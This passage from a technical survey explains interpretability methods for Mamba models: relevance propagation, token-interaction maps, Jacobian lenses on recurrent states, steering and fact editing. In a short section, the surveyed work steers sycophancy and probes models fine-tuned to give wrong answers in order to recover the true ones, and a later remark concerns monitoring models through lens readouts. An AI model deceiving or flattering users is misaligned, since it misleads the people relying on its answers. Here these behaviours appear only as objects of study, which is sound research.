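| Random ranking | −0.001 | 0.007 |
| Gradient × input | −0.018 | −0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 | 0.322 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 | 0.452 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 | 0.341 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 2.548 | 0.820 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 1.157 |

Most of the gain comes from the SSM rule. Removing it lowers the ImageNet score from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing the gate rule lowers it to 4.022 and removing the SiLU rule to 4.618. The attention-based scores for language models may be less reliable, because no public code existed for that case and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own versions.

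They also checked conservation directly and found that the relevance scores nearly add up to the model's output. This is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a method designed to add up passes the test trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out. The removal test is more informative, but its result can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) compared their own method with MambaLRP on VMamba, an image model that scans a picture in four directions. Their method was clearly better when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but only matched MambaLRP when they blurred them.

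MambaLIFT addresses a more basic limitation of hidden attention and MambaLRP, which is that both take the decay as given. In the three-token example, the model computes the last step size from the third token, and its value of 2 erases most of what the first two tokens stored. Both methods credit the third token only for what it wrote. If it had written nothing in this channel, it would get no credit there, even though it erased most of the memory.

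Kakati and Puhan instead explain the difference between a class's score for an image and its score for a reference image, which is random noise in their main experiments. Wherever the model multiplies quantities together, they divide the resulting change among the factors, so a change in step size receives its own share. The shares add up exactly to the difference in score. However, Kakati and Puhan found that the shares do not predict the effect of intervening on one mechanism, and they do not claim that the shares are causal.

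Attributions could help check whether a model had a sound basis for a correct answer. In one of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' examples, a Mamba model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long filler text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model produced the right number, but MambaLRP assigned high relevance to the room number instead of the passkey. Changing the room number and rerunning the model would directly test whether the answer came from the room number.

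### LaTIM: one vector for each pair of tokens

MambaLRP normally gives one score per input for the whole model. To measure how much each token contributes to each of the others within a layer, *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) writes the block's output as a sum over tokens, including the parts that hidden attention omits.

The obstacle is the SiLU after the convolution, because it acts on a mixture of four tokens and does not split into separate parts. For instance, $\mathrm{SiLU}(1+1)$ is 1.76, but $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) + \mathrm{SiLU}(1)$ is 1.46. LaTIM accepts this error and uses

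$$\tilde x_s \approx \sum_{k=0}^{3} \mathrm{SiLU}(w_k \odot x_{s-k})$$

where $w_k$ are the convolution weights and the constant term is left out. Pitorro and Treviso also tried polynomial approximations of SiLU, which had larger errors.

Token $j$ can now enter the state at any position from $j$ to $j+3$. Its contribution to the block's output at token $i$ is

$$T_{i \leftarrow j} = W_{\text{out}}\Big(\mathrm{SiLU}(z_i) \odot \sum_{k=0}^{3} \big(\alpha_{i,j+k} + \delta_{i,j+k} D\big) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(w_k \odot x_j)\Big)$$

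Here $\alpha_{i,j+k}$ is a vector of hidden attention weights, one per channel, and is zero for positions after $i$. $\delta_{i,j+k}$ is 1 when the two positions are the same and 0 otherwise. Mamba-2 also normalises the vector after the output gate. LaTIM computes the normalisation scale from the full vector and applies that same scale to each token's share.

Researchers reduce the resulting vector to a single number, most simply by taking its length ($\ell_2$ norm). ALTI instead measures how much the layer's output would shrink without that token's contribution. ALTI-Logit traces the contributions through all the layers to the logit of the output token.

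Pitorro and Treviso first trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens. They counted a link from a copied token as correct if it led to the source token or one of its immediate neighbours. On Mamba-1, hidden attention had an average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.36, MambaLRP 0.22 and the ALTI version of LaTIM 0.47. On Mamba-2, hidden attention scored 0.49 and the $\ell_2$ version of LaTIM 0.86. The test is valid only if the model copies by drawing on the matching source token. This is plausible, but no intervention confirmed it.

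They then fine-tuned Mamba models to translate German into English and compared the maps with human annotations of which words correspond. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, the alignment error (lower is better) was 0.84 for hidden attention, 0.50 for MambaLRP and 0.46 for the $\ell_2$ version of LaTIM. The comparison slightly favours LaTIM, because the LaTIM and hidden attention figures come from the best single layer, whereas MambaLRP covers the whole model. LaTIM's whole-model version had an error of 0.68, worse than MambaLRP's.

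The SiLU approximation does not seem to limit these results. Pitorro and Treviso continued training a Mamba-2 model with the SiLU removed, which makes the decomposition exact. In a second German–English test, its alignment error was 0.46, the same as for a model that had the extra training but kept its SiLU. Translation quality was nearly the same, at 83.3 against 83.6.

LaTIM also produced a plausible map of a retrieval failure. Mamba-2 models find a single passkey in a text almost every time, but the 370-million-parameter model's accuracy at 1,024 tokens falls to 58% with two keys and 33% with four. In one error, the model returned the number for a different key. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, while the hidden attention map put weight on words such as "determined" and "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso call the hidden attention map misleading, although they did not test which of those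 tokens the model depended on.

### Comparison with human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared explanations of image classifiers with eye-tracking data from people looking at the same images. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba on bird photographs, face photographs and chest X-rays. The first three columns below give the correlation between explanation and gaze on test images. The last column gives the overall overlap for the X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 1.

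| Model and explanation method | Birds | Faces | X-rays | X-ray overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Vision transformer, LRP-based | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer with frozen layers, LRP-based | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 |

On birds and faces, Vision Mamba's maps are much further from human gaze than the other models' maps. On X-rays, they have the highest overlap with gaze but no correlation with it. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the model finds the right region but distributes relevance within it differently from a radiologist. A map spread evenly over the image could also produce high overlap and no correlation if the gaze record is broad too.

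Another possible explanation for the X-ray result is the training set-up. Stefani and colleagues froze almost all of Vision Mamba's layers and trained only the final classifier and one special token. When they did the same to the transformer, its X-ray overlap rose and its correlation fell to about zero, as they had found for Mamba. Freezing does not explain the gap on birds, where the frozen transformer still reached 0.57.

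Other differences make it hard to draw conclusions about architecture. Each type of model had its own explanation method, and the comparison discarded MambaLRP's negative scores because gaze data has no equivalent. The paper also describes a version of MambaLRP that treats the output gate as a constant, the variant that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found less faithful. The X-ray gaze data came from a single radiologist, and Vision Mamba classified only 64% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 79% for ResNet-50 and 81% for the fully trained transformer. If a model relies on the background, a faithful explanation of it should not match human gaze, even in a better-controlled study.

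### Whether an attention map explains an output

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are a poor guide to why a model made a prediction, partly because they could construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a trained model might never produce such weights, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the objection but note that attention maps have been widely useful for transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take it as a reason to use relevance propagation instead.

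The objection is weaker for Mamba in one respect. A softmax head's weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful, so some of its large weights may mean little. Mamba doesn't have this constraint, so a channel can give every token a weight near zero.

In other respects, Mamba's maps are harder to interpret than a transformer's. Researchers can plot a transformer head's matrix as it is, whereas a readable Mamba map is an average over hundreds or thousands of channels whose weights may cancel out. The convolution makes it less clear which token a weight belongs to, and the output gate can cancel the effect of a large weight. A token in Mamba can also erase what earlier tokens stored, so that no later position in the layer can use it. Softmax attention has no counterpart to this erasure, and the erasing token's own weight does not show it.

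The objection is stronger for raw hidden attention than for a transformer's attention map, and the test results partly support this. Methods that cover more of the block did better than hidden attention in both the removal and alignment tests, but Ali and colleagues' raw maps were no worse than a transformer's at picking out objects. LaTIM accounts for the convolution and the output gate but still treats the selection gate as fixed. None of these scores replaces an intervention, but the layer's matrix form lets researchers perform one by setting a chosen $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero and measuring what changes.

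## Reading and steering the residual stream and the recurrent state

Attributions show which tokens a prediction drew on, but not what the model computed from them. To find out, researchers decode the model's internal vectors into words or labels, then edit the vectors to test whether the decoded content affects the output. In a transformer, they usually do both in the residual stream. In Mamba, they can also use the recurrent state.

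### First tests on recurrent models

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV: steering vectors, the tuned lens, and probes used to find the right answer inside a model trained to give a wrong one.

For steering, Paulo and colleagues compared chat versions of Mamba and its matched transformer, BTLM, and chat versions of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV and Llama 2. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. One question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They computed each steering vector from the residual stream at the answer letter, then added it with a multiplier usually between −3 and 3.

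Steering had modest effects in both smaller models, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It barely affected sycophancy in either. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so steering at a typical layer had a smaller effect. Steering had less effect on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, but the effect was more predictable, because a larger multiplier did not always have a larger effect on Llama 2.

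Paulo and colleagues expected the recurrent state to be an easier target for steering, because it compresses the whole text into one place. Steering the state worked in both recurrent models. Combining it with steering the residual stream had slightly more effect than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest this is because steering the residual stream already changes what the layers write to their states.

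The state does have a practical advantage because one edit can last, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. In an RWKV experiment, half the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English" was added at the last token before the response, and the model then wrote its story about dogs in French. The evidence for this use of state steering is a handful of sample stories, with no success rates.

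On three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Predictions from Mamba's early layers were worse than those from the other models' early layers. Paulo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve recurrence. They attribute the difference to Mamba's use of the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes an early-layer lens return the input token.

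For the probes, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. Scores varied widely across tasks. The Mamba probe scored 0.97 on sentiment but did no better than chance on two of the arithmetic tasks.

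These probes read only the residual stream, although Yarden and colleagues later probed Mamba-2's states and gates for signs that a token matters to a retrieval question. Probing also requires a labelled dataset for each property. A lens needs no labels, but the logit lens cannot decode a recurrent state because the unembedding matrix can only multiply vectors of the residual stream's width.

### The Jacobian lens in transformers

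*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a lens that can be extended to recurrent states. The lens uses derivatives, which measure how the model's final vectors would change if an internal vector changed slightly. A table of these derivatives, with one row per output number and one column per input number, is called a Jacobian.

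Write $r_{l,t}$ for the residual stream after layer $l$ at token $t$, and $r_{L,t'}$ for the final layer's vector at token $t'$. The procedure has three steps. The first is to run the model on a text and compute how a small change in $r_{l,t}$ affects the final vectors at that token and all later ones. The second is to average the result over tokens and over about a thousand texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial r_{l,t}}\sum_{t' \ge t} r_{L,t'}\right]$$

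The third step is to multiply a new activation by this matrix and decode the result with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\, r_{l,t})$$

The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context.

A toy residual stream with two coordinates shows how multiplying by the Jacobian $J_l$ differs from using the logit lens. Suppose $W_U$ reads the word "spider" from the second coordinate, but a middle layer stores the concept in the first, as the vector $(3, 0)$. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If later layers add 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second, the Jacobian contains that 0.8, and multiplying by it gives $(3, 2.4)$, so "spider" scores 2.4. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix.

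The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it is less suited to finding intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider before it can answer 8. Gurnee and colleagues found that on such prompts the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer, while the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

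The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, that word's row of $W_U J_l$, which researchers can use to edit activations. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual questions, these swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

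The lens has directions only for single tokens, so a word that the tokeniser splits has none, and some of its readouts make no sense to a human reader. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typo-correction results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of experimenter error or the weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so that test did not show that the model used the intermediate step.

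### Extending the lens to the recurrent state

Wang and Reid replaced the residual vector in the derivative with the recurrent state, which makes the resulting matrix much wider. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, it maps a layer's 81,920 state values to the 2,560 coordinates of the final residual stream. The decoding step is unchanged.

A state can affect the output through what the layer reads from it at the current token, and through the next state, which inherits part of it. Wang and Reid therefore compute the derivative backwards from the end of the text. If $R_t$ is the effect through the current readout and $S_t$ is the total effect, then for a Mamba-1 channel

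$$S_t = R_t + S_{t+1} \odot \exp(\Delta_{t+1} A)$$

In the earlier three-token example, $A = -1$ and the step sizes are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the direct effect $R_t$ is always 1, the third state has a total effect of 1, the second has $1 + 0.905 \times 1 = 1.905$, and the first has $1 + 0.905 \times 1.905 = 2.724$. If the last step size rises to 2, the total effects of the second and first states fall to 1.135 and 2.027.

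Like hidden attention, the formula treats the step sizes as fixed. But here this is exact for a given text, because a layer computes its gates from its input, not from its own state. Wang and Reid also fitted a simpler lens that keeps only $R_t$.

The residual lens and the state lens produce vectors in the same coordinates, so the vectors can be added. Scaling each vector to length one before adding them worked best on Mamba-2.

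Wang and Reid fitted the lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, without concept labels. They studied Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3, with a Pythia transformer and the hybrid Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for comparison. As a control, they shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the lens. This keeps the same values but they no longer line up with the lens, so a high score on the shuffled state would mean that the method finds concepts regardless of what the state encodes.

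### Which concepts the lenses recover

The tests, from Gurnee and colleagues, are six families of prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as a partial result in arithmetic, a planned rhyme or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. For each concept, Wang and Reid took its best rank across all layers in the lens's word list. The score summarises how often that rank falls within the top $k$ words, for $k$ from 1 to 100, with more weight on small $k$. A score of 1 means every concept ranked first in at least one layer. The score does not measure whether the model answered correctly.

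These are the scores for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2:

| Task family | Residual, logit lens | Residual, tuned lens | Residual, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | Shuffled state | Residual and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
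| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state lens beats every residual lens on all six families, and the shuffled control shows that the state's larger size alone does not explain this. On order of operations, the Jacobian lens scores 0.795 on the state and 0.460 on the residual stream. Much of that gap comes from the Jacobian lens doing poorly on the residual stream, where the tuned lens reaches 0.666. The advantage is much clearer on typo correction, where the state lens leads the best residual lens by 0.40.

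The Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses on all six families in Pythia, but it was weak on Mamba-2's residual stream. This may be because the average Jacobian represents individual texts badly. On a scale where 1 means that two Jacobians point the same way, Jacobians from different texts had an average similarity of 0.03 at Mamba-2's first layer and 0.54 near the end. Wang and Reid did not test whether this causes the low scores.

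Every method nearly fails on poetry. The state's 0.101 is the best score from a single source, but even a shuffled state gets 0.049.

The pattern was similar in the other Mamba models. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six families in Mamba-1 and four or five in Mamba-3. Adding the two readouts beat the residual lens alone on at least five families in every model. These comparisons depend on knowing which concept to look for and using its best layer, whereas someone monitoring a model would have to pick out the relevant word from dozens of lists without that knowledge.

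Wang and Reid also checked whether the residual stream and the state share a compact format for concepts. They found 16 directions that both lenses were highly sensitive to. Keeping only those directions cut Mamba-2's combined score on two-step facts from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them lowered it to 0.643. The residual stream and the state overlap, but most of the readable content lies outside the directions where they overlap most.

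### How long a concept stays readable

A recurrent state should be able to hold a concept while the residual stream carries other information. In one prompt, Wang and Reid give Mamba-2 an unfinished sentence about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is located. The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, but at layer 28 the state lens ranks it first from the end of "Needle" through the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model reads "its northern border", then returns to first place at the end.

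This does not show that the model used "Seattle" to reach its answer, Canada. The answer depends on the state of Washington, and the city could just be an association that persists. By contrast, in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never in the state lens's top 100, and Mamba-2 still gave the right month number.

For a less selective test, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. The residual lens recovered an average of 2.1 in Pythia.

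The counts depend heavily on how many layers the researchers read. Mamba-1's count was 0.3 when they read only some of its layers and 7.5 when they read 63. The comparison with Pythia also doesn't show that Mamba remembers more, since the researchers didn't ask the models to recite the list. A transformer keeps earlier words in its key-value cache, so it has little need to hold them in the current token's residual stream.

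### What happens after an edit

Wang and Reid tested whether readable concepts affect the output by comparing two ways of replacing one concept with another. Let $x$ be the activation, and let $a$ and $b$ be the unit-length lens directions for the old and new concepts. Coordinate exchange, the method from the transformer work, measures how much of each direction $x$ contains and swaps the two amounts. If $x$ already contains more of the new concept than the old one, the swap weakens the new concept. For example, if $x$ contains 1 unit of the old concept and 3 of the new one, the swap reduces the new concept to 1.

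Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes towards the new concept:

$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, the same activation ends up with 0 units of the old concept and 4 of the new one. Without the absolute value, a negative $x \cdot a$ would make the edit push the activation away from the target.

The simplest test of an edit is whether it can change the word the model outputs. For example, if a model answers "Name a country" with "Canada", the researchers try to replace "Canada" with "Brazil" and count a success if "Brazil" enters the top five predictions. A harder test uses two-step questions. After an edit from "Einstein" to "Newton", a question about the physicist's first name should produce "Isaac". The table gives results for editing the residual stream and recurrent state together, except in Pythia, where only the residual stream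 is edited.

| Model | New word in top five: exchange | New word in top five: guarded | Correct two-step answers out of 90: exchange | Correct two-step answers out of 90: guarded | Guarded edits that output the new concept itself, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 5 | 2 | 72 |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 6 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 6 | 0 | 74 |
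| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 21% | 100% | 15 | 1 | 73 |

Guarded edits are very good at making a model produce a chosen word. Edits to the state alone also work, with success rates from 65% in Mamba-1 to 91% in Mamba-3, while random edits of the same size almost always fail. In Mamba-2, reversing the edit never succeeded and made the target word less likely in every trial. The guarded and exchange edits differ in size, so the table doesn't show which would be more effective at the same size.

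On the two-step questions, the same edits mostly made the model output the edited concept itself. For example, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" where the question called for "Isaac". This may be because the lens's directions raise the probability of producing a particular word, so a strong push along one could override the rest of the question. Wang and Reid leave the cause open, since the edit could also have disrupted the relation that the question asks about.

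The low success rates also reflect the models' limited ability. Before any edit, the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, and even a perfect edit cannot make a model produce Newton's first name if it has not learned it. Gurnee and colleagues' higher success rates came from much more capable models.

The best evidence that the state can affect reasoning comes from Mamba-3. Guarded edits to its state alone produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 questions, compared with 1 for random edits. One edit changed "elephant" to "snake" in a question about the animal's nose, and the model answered "tongue", as intended. When the researchers also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake", and total successes fell from 16 to zero. Edits to the state and the residual stream can therefore interfere with each other, even though combining the two improves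 reading.

In Mamba-2, the state is easy to read but hard to use for changing an answer. Guarded edits to it produced 2 of 90 requested answers, one of which the model gave even without the edit. Wang and Reid also removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from the state at every token in the middle half of the network, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have relied on a copy of the removed information in the residual stream, or the lens directions may have captured only part of each concept. Nanda argues that in transformers, errors in a lens direction matter more for edits than for reading, because an edit adds the error to the activation and an ablation leaves part of the concept behind.

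### The missing part in hybrid models

In a pure Mamba model, nearly all the information available to a layer is in the residual stream and the recurrent state. In a hybrid model, the attention layers can also retrieve information directly from earlier tokens.

Wang and Reid's combined readout for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning covers the residual stream and the states of its Mamba-2 layers, but not the stored keys and values in its attention layers. If a concept is missing from the readout, the model may still hold it in those keys and values and retrieve it when needed. Applying the residual lens at earlier tokens could give some indication of what is stored, since attention computes its keys and values from the residual vectors there, but it would not show what a later token will retrieve.

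On Nemotron, adding the state improved on the residual Jacobian lens in four of six task families, but the residual Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in only one. With the unguarded version of the steering formula, editing the residual stream produced 31 of 90 requested two-step answers. Editing the state alone produced none, and editing both produced 31. The comparison is biased toward the residual stream because the researchers edited it in 27 layers and the state in only 12.

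Editing Nemotron's state did affect its output in a separate test, where the researchers inserted a word's direction into the state and supplied the start of an answer saying that the model had detected an injected thought. Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. The effect of a state edit on the output thus varies greatly between models and tasks, and a failed edit in a hybrid is weak evidence that its state does not matter.

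### Scaling activations to improve performance

Researchers can also steer a model to try to improve its performance on tasks. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues looked for places where Mamba squeezes information through too narrow a channel, then multiplied the activations there by a constant (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, ICML 2026).

They first compared the layers of the 130-million-parameter Mamba using a method that splits a model's weights into sparsely used parts. Layer 20 stood out on several measures. Removing it changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbouring layer. Of layer 20's 768 activation components, which they call subspaces, they kept the 668 whose values varied most across texts. They set each to zero in turn and measured the effect on next-token accuracy. The final intervention multiplies 435 components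 by 5 and another 155 by 2. The 435 were chosen for the larger factor because setting any one of them to zero lowered accuracy by at least 2%.

Mohan and colleagues tested the same settings, chosen on general text, on six benchmarks for question answering, reasoning, instruction following and long texts. They report an average improvement of 8.27%. They mention seven models in their abstract, but five besides Mamba-130M in their description of the set-up.

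Some of the paper's figures conflict. For Mamba-130M, it reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, which is impossible unless the two use different scales. In a separate comparison of layers, the chosen intervention, steering layer 20, left IFEval accuracy at the unsteered baseline of 72.5%, while steering other layers lowered it.

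Steering also helps larger models less. On 1,000-token inputs from RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts, steering raised the average score by 5.8 points for the 130-million-parameter Mamba, 1.9 points for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Even a reliable gain would not show that Mohan and colleagues had found a bottleneck. The intervention scales 590 of 768 components, so it acts on most of the layer rather than on a narrow channel. Increasing a layer's contribution could help simply because the trained model gives that layer too little weight. Some of the diagnostic evidence also seems to count against a bottleneck. Layer 20 had the highest entropy and effective rank of the layers they compared, and both usually indicate that activity is spread out rather than concentrated in a few parts.

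As further support, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified design, Stable-Mamba, which scored higher than the original on all three long-text benchmarks. But Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including sparse attention and memory at several timescales. They did not test these separately, so any of them could have produced the gain without removing a bottleneck in layer 20.

The spider-to-ant swap is a stricter test of understanding because it must produce a particular answer, 6, which most wrong accounts of the vector would not predict. An equally specific test of the bottleneck would identify information that is present before layer 20 and lost after it, then check whether scaling the layer restores that information and improves the answers that depend on it more than other answers.

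## Tracing facts and circuits by intervention

A concept can be readable in Mamba's state without affecting the answer. To find the parts of a model that do affect the answer, researchers replace or block internal values at a chosen layer and token and measure how the output changes. They have used this method to study how Mamba recalls facts learned in training and how it retrieves information from earlier in the same text.

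### Patching when tokens share a state

Activation patching can run in two directions, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls noising and denoising. Noising inserts a component's value from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt. A drop in performance indicates that the component is necessary. Denoising inserts a value from the original run into the altered one, and a recovery in performance indicates that the component is sufficient.

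In a transformer, an experimenter can also block attention between two tokens. Setting an attention head's score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax makes the attention weight zero, so the later token receives no information from the earlier one through that head.

A Mamba layer has no separate links between tokens to cut. Replacing the recurrent state $h_t$ changes all the information the layer has kept from tokens up to $t$, so it can show that the state matters but not which token mattered. Replacing the convolution output $\tilde x_t$ changes what the layer writes at one position, but in Mamba-1 it also changes the gates there. The closest match to cutting a link is setting one hidden attention weight to zero, or equivalently subtracting the corresponding contribution from the layer's readout.

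Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried the subtraction and found that the model could often still use the blocked token. This is because the convolution leaves traces of token $k$ in the next three writes, which remain after the write at position $k$ is removed, and the SiLU makes those traces hard to separate out exactly.

### Where Mamba recalls a fact

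In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models to the middle feed-forward layers as they process the last token of the subject's name. Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, with a Pythia transformer of the same size for comparison.

They used 400 facts of six kinds, such as which sport an athlete plays. One prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", and its altered version named Pelé instead. They copied values from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered:

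$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{altered}}}$$

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.5.

Patching the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, as in GPT, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where the vector already contains the results of most of the computation. Around layer 46 of 64, the effect at the subject almost disappeared and the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1. Pythia showed a similar but less sharp division.

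In a transformer, feed-forward layers produce the effect at the subject, and attention produces the effect at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues looked for the same split in Mamba by patching parts of the block, ten layers at a time. The readout $y_t$ behaved like attention, with a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, but no part behaved like a feed-forward layer. The block's output had strong effects in both places, and the output gate had only a weak effect at the subject.

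Sharma and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while freezing one component at its altered values. Freezing the block's output did the most damage, followed by freezing the output gate and then the readout. They take this as evidence that $W_{\text{out}}$, the matrix that produces the block's output, is important. However, $W_{\text{out}}$ acts on the product of the readout and the output gate, so freezing its output blocks both of them and should do more damage than freezing either alone.

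To isolate $W_{\text{out}}$, they subtracted the separate effects of the readout and the gate from the effect of the block's output, and part of the effect at the subject remained. This doesn't settle the matter either, because restoring the readout and the gate together would restore the block's output exactly. The remainder therefore measures how the two branches work in combination.

### Editing a fact with a rank-one change

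Meng and colleagues also introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single fact by changing a single matrix. It treats a matrix $W$ as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, it adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}$$

The new matrix returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and gives the same output as before for any key perpendicular to $u$. Suppose $W$ doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second unchanged, so it returns $(2,0)$ for the key $(1,0)$. With $u = k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (0,3)$, the edited matrix returns $(0,3)$ for that key and still returns $(0,1)$ for the key $(0,1)$. But the output for $(0.5, 1)$, which partly overlaps with the edited key, changes from $(1,1)$ to $(0, 2.5)$. An edit can affect related subjects in the same way.

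ROME uses the matrix's input at the subject's last token as the key. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer while changing unrelated answers as little as possible. For example, an edit might make the model answer England when asked which country has Emmanuel Macron as president, but the model should still answer the United States for Joe Biden.

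In transformers, ROME edits $W_2$, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no such layer, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of the block's three large projections: $W_x$ (which feeds the convolution and state), $W_z$ (which feeds the output gate) and $W_{\text{out}}$. They tested 2,000 edits at each layer. Their score for the edits combined how often the new answer became more likely than the old one, how often this held when they reworded the prompt, and how often the answers for similar subjects stayed correct.

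Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers, but edits to $W_x$ in early layers often failed on reworded prompts, and edits to $W_z$ became unreliable at some middle layers. $W_{\text{out}}$ gave the best results overall, although its scores fell after about layer 43. For editing, $W_{\text{out}}$ is therefore the nearest equivalent of a transformer's $W_2$, even though $W_z$ looks like the closer match from the layout of the block, since its output bypasses the state just as a feed-forward layer bypasses attention.

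Sharma and colleagues describe the results for $W_{\text{out}}$ as similar to those for Pythia's $W_2$, with good generalisation and specificity at a range of layers. A successful edit is only weak evidence of where Mamba stored the fact, because the same fact can be changed through three different matrices and at many layers. Earlier work on transformers, which they cite, also found that the best places to edit are not always the ones that patching identifies.

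They also tested how the model gets from a subject to an answer. They replaced all the computation after the subject's vector with one linear map and an offset, estimated from the derivatives on five examples. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact, compared with 11 for Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers.

### Blocking the flow of a fact between tokens

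Sharma and colleagues could not cut single links cleanly, so they blocked whole tokens. They replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, again in ten layers at a time. This stops the token's information from reaching any later token through those layers.

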